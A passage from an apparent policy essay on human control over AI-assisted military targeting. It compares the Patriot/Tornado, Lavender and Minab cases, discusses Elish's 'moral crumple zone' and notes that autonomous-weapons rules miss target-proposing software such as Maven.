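| Information | One radar track | Little beyond the name, by the officers' account | An outdated record, perhaps with warnings | Live video until the link fails |
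| Time | About a minute | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Not public | Until marking the target |
| Freedom to refuse | Yes, but trained to trust the system | Formally yes, under pressure for more targets | Formally yes | Yes, until the link fails |
| Main evidence | Official inquiry | Unnamed officers; the military disputes it | UN mission; unnamed officials | Armed forces and manufacturers |

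More time would have helped the Patriot crew little unless they had received information from outside the battery during it. The officer in Gaza, if he described his work accurately, needed both more time and a duty to examine the evidence behind each name.

If staff saw warnings before the Minab attack and could have acted on them, they had a real opportunity to prevent it and did not take it, so Minab may not be a case of nominal approval. Holland Michel points out that a person can have all the means of control without any standing obligation to use them. The warnings that CNN's sources describe had much the same purpose as the forced checks he recommends, but staff could apparently proceed without checking anything. A screen that blocked approval until someone entered the date of a recent image would be harder to ignore, at least until entering it became a habit.

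### The moral crumple zone

A person who gives only nominal approval is still on record as having approved. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how a human operator can take the blame for an accident, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

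One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding the situation, but Elish emphasises the design that misled them.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado avoided this mistake. The soldiers had pressed the button, but the board also examined the software's criteria, the missing equipment and the training. If it had examined only the crew's actions, the same faults would have remained in every other battery.

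Pentagon officials stress that human commanders decide on strikes, and all the published accounts of the Minab case agree. But this emphasis directs attention to whoever approved the Minab strike. That person was not the one who left the record uncorrected after 2019, and may have had no say in the staff cuts or the pace of the campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls for both accountability and reform, and the organization's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

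Blame can also shift from people to the machine. If officials attributed the strike to Maven, the people who ignored its warnings might escape scrutiny, as Filler feared. Elish's idea is a reason to look beyond the nearest person, but that person may still be at fault. The UN mission attributed recklessness to "the US", but a criminal court would have to decide which individuals knew of the risk.

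### Rules for weapons that miss targeting software

Most of the proposed rules on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike, because people chose the missile's target and Maven only proposes targets. The strike therefore needed none of the senior reviews that the Pentagon's directive requires for autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's proposed limits would not have covered it. The same is true of Lavender when the strike uses an ordinary bomb.

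On the published evidence, the mistake in Minab was a database entry that had been wrong for more than six years. It happened well before the launch, at a stage these rules do not cover. The rules focus more on cases such as a drone that searches for a few minutes, which is a reasonable concern because nobody may be able to stop the drone.

The duty to verify targets does apply to it, and the UN mission relied on that duty in its findings about the school. But the duty does not specify how old a record may be, who must check it or what should happen when the software flags it as out of date. Under the House committee's proposal, the Pentagon would decide whether to fill these gaps. Central Command has already strengthened its procedures for refreshing intelligence before a strike, but it can relax them without asking anyone outside the military.

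Designers could build more of these checks into the software. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.
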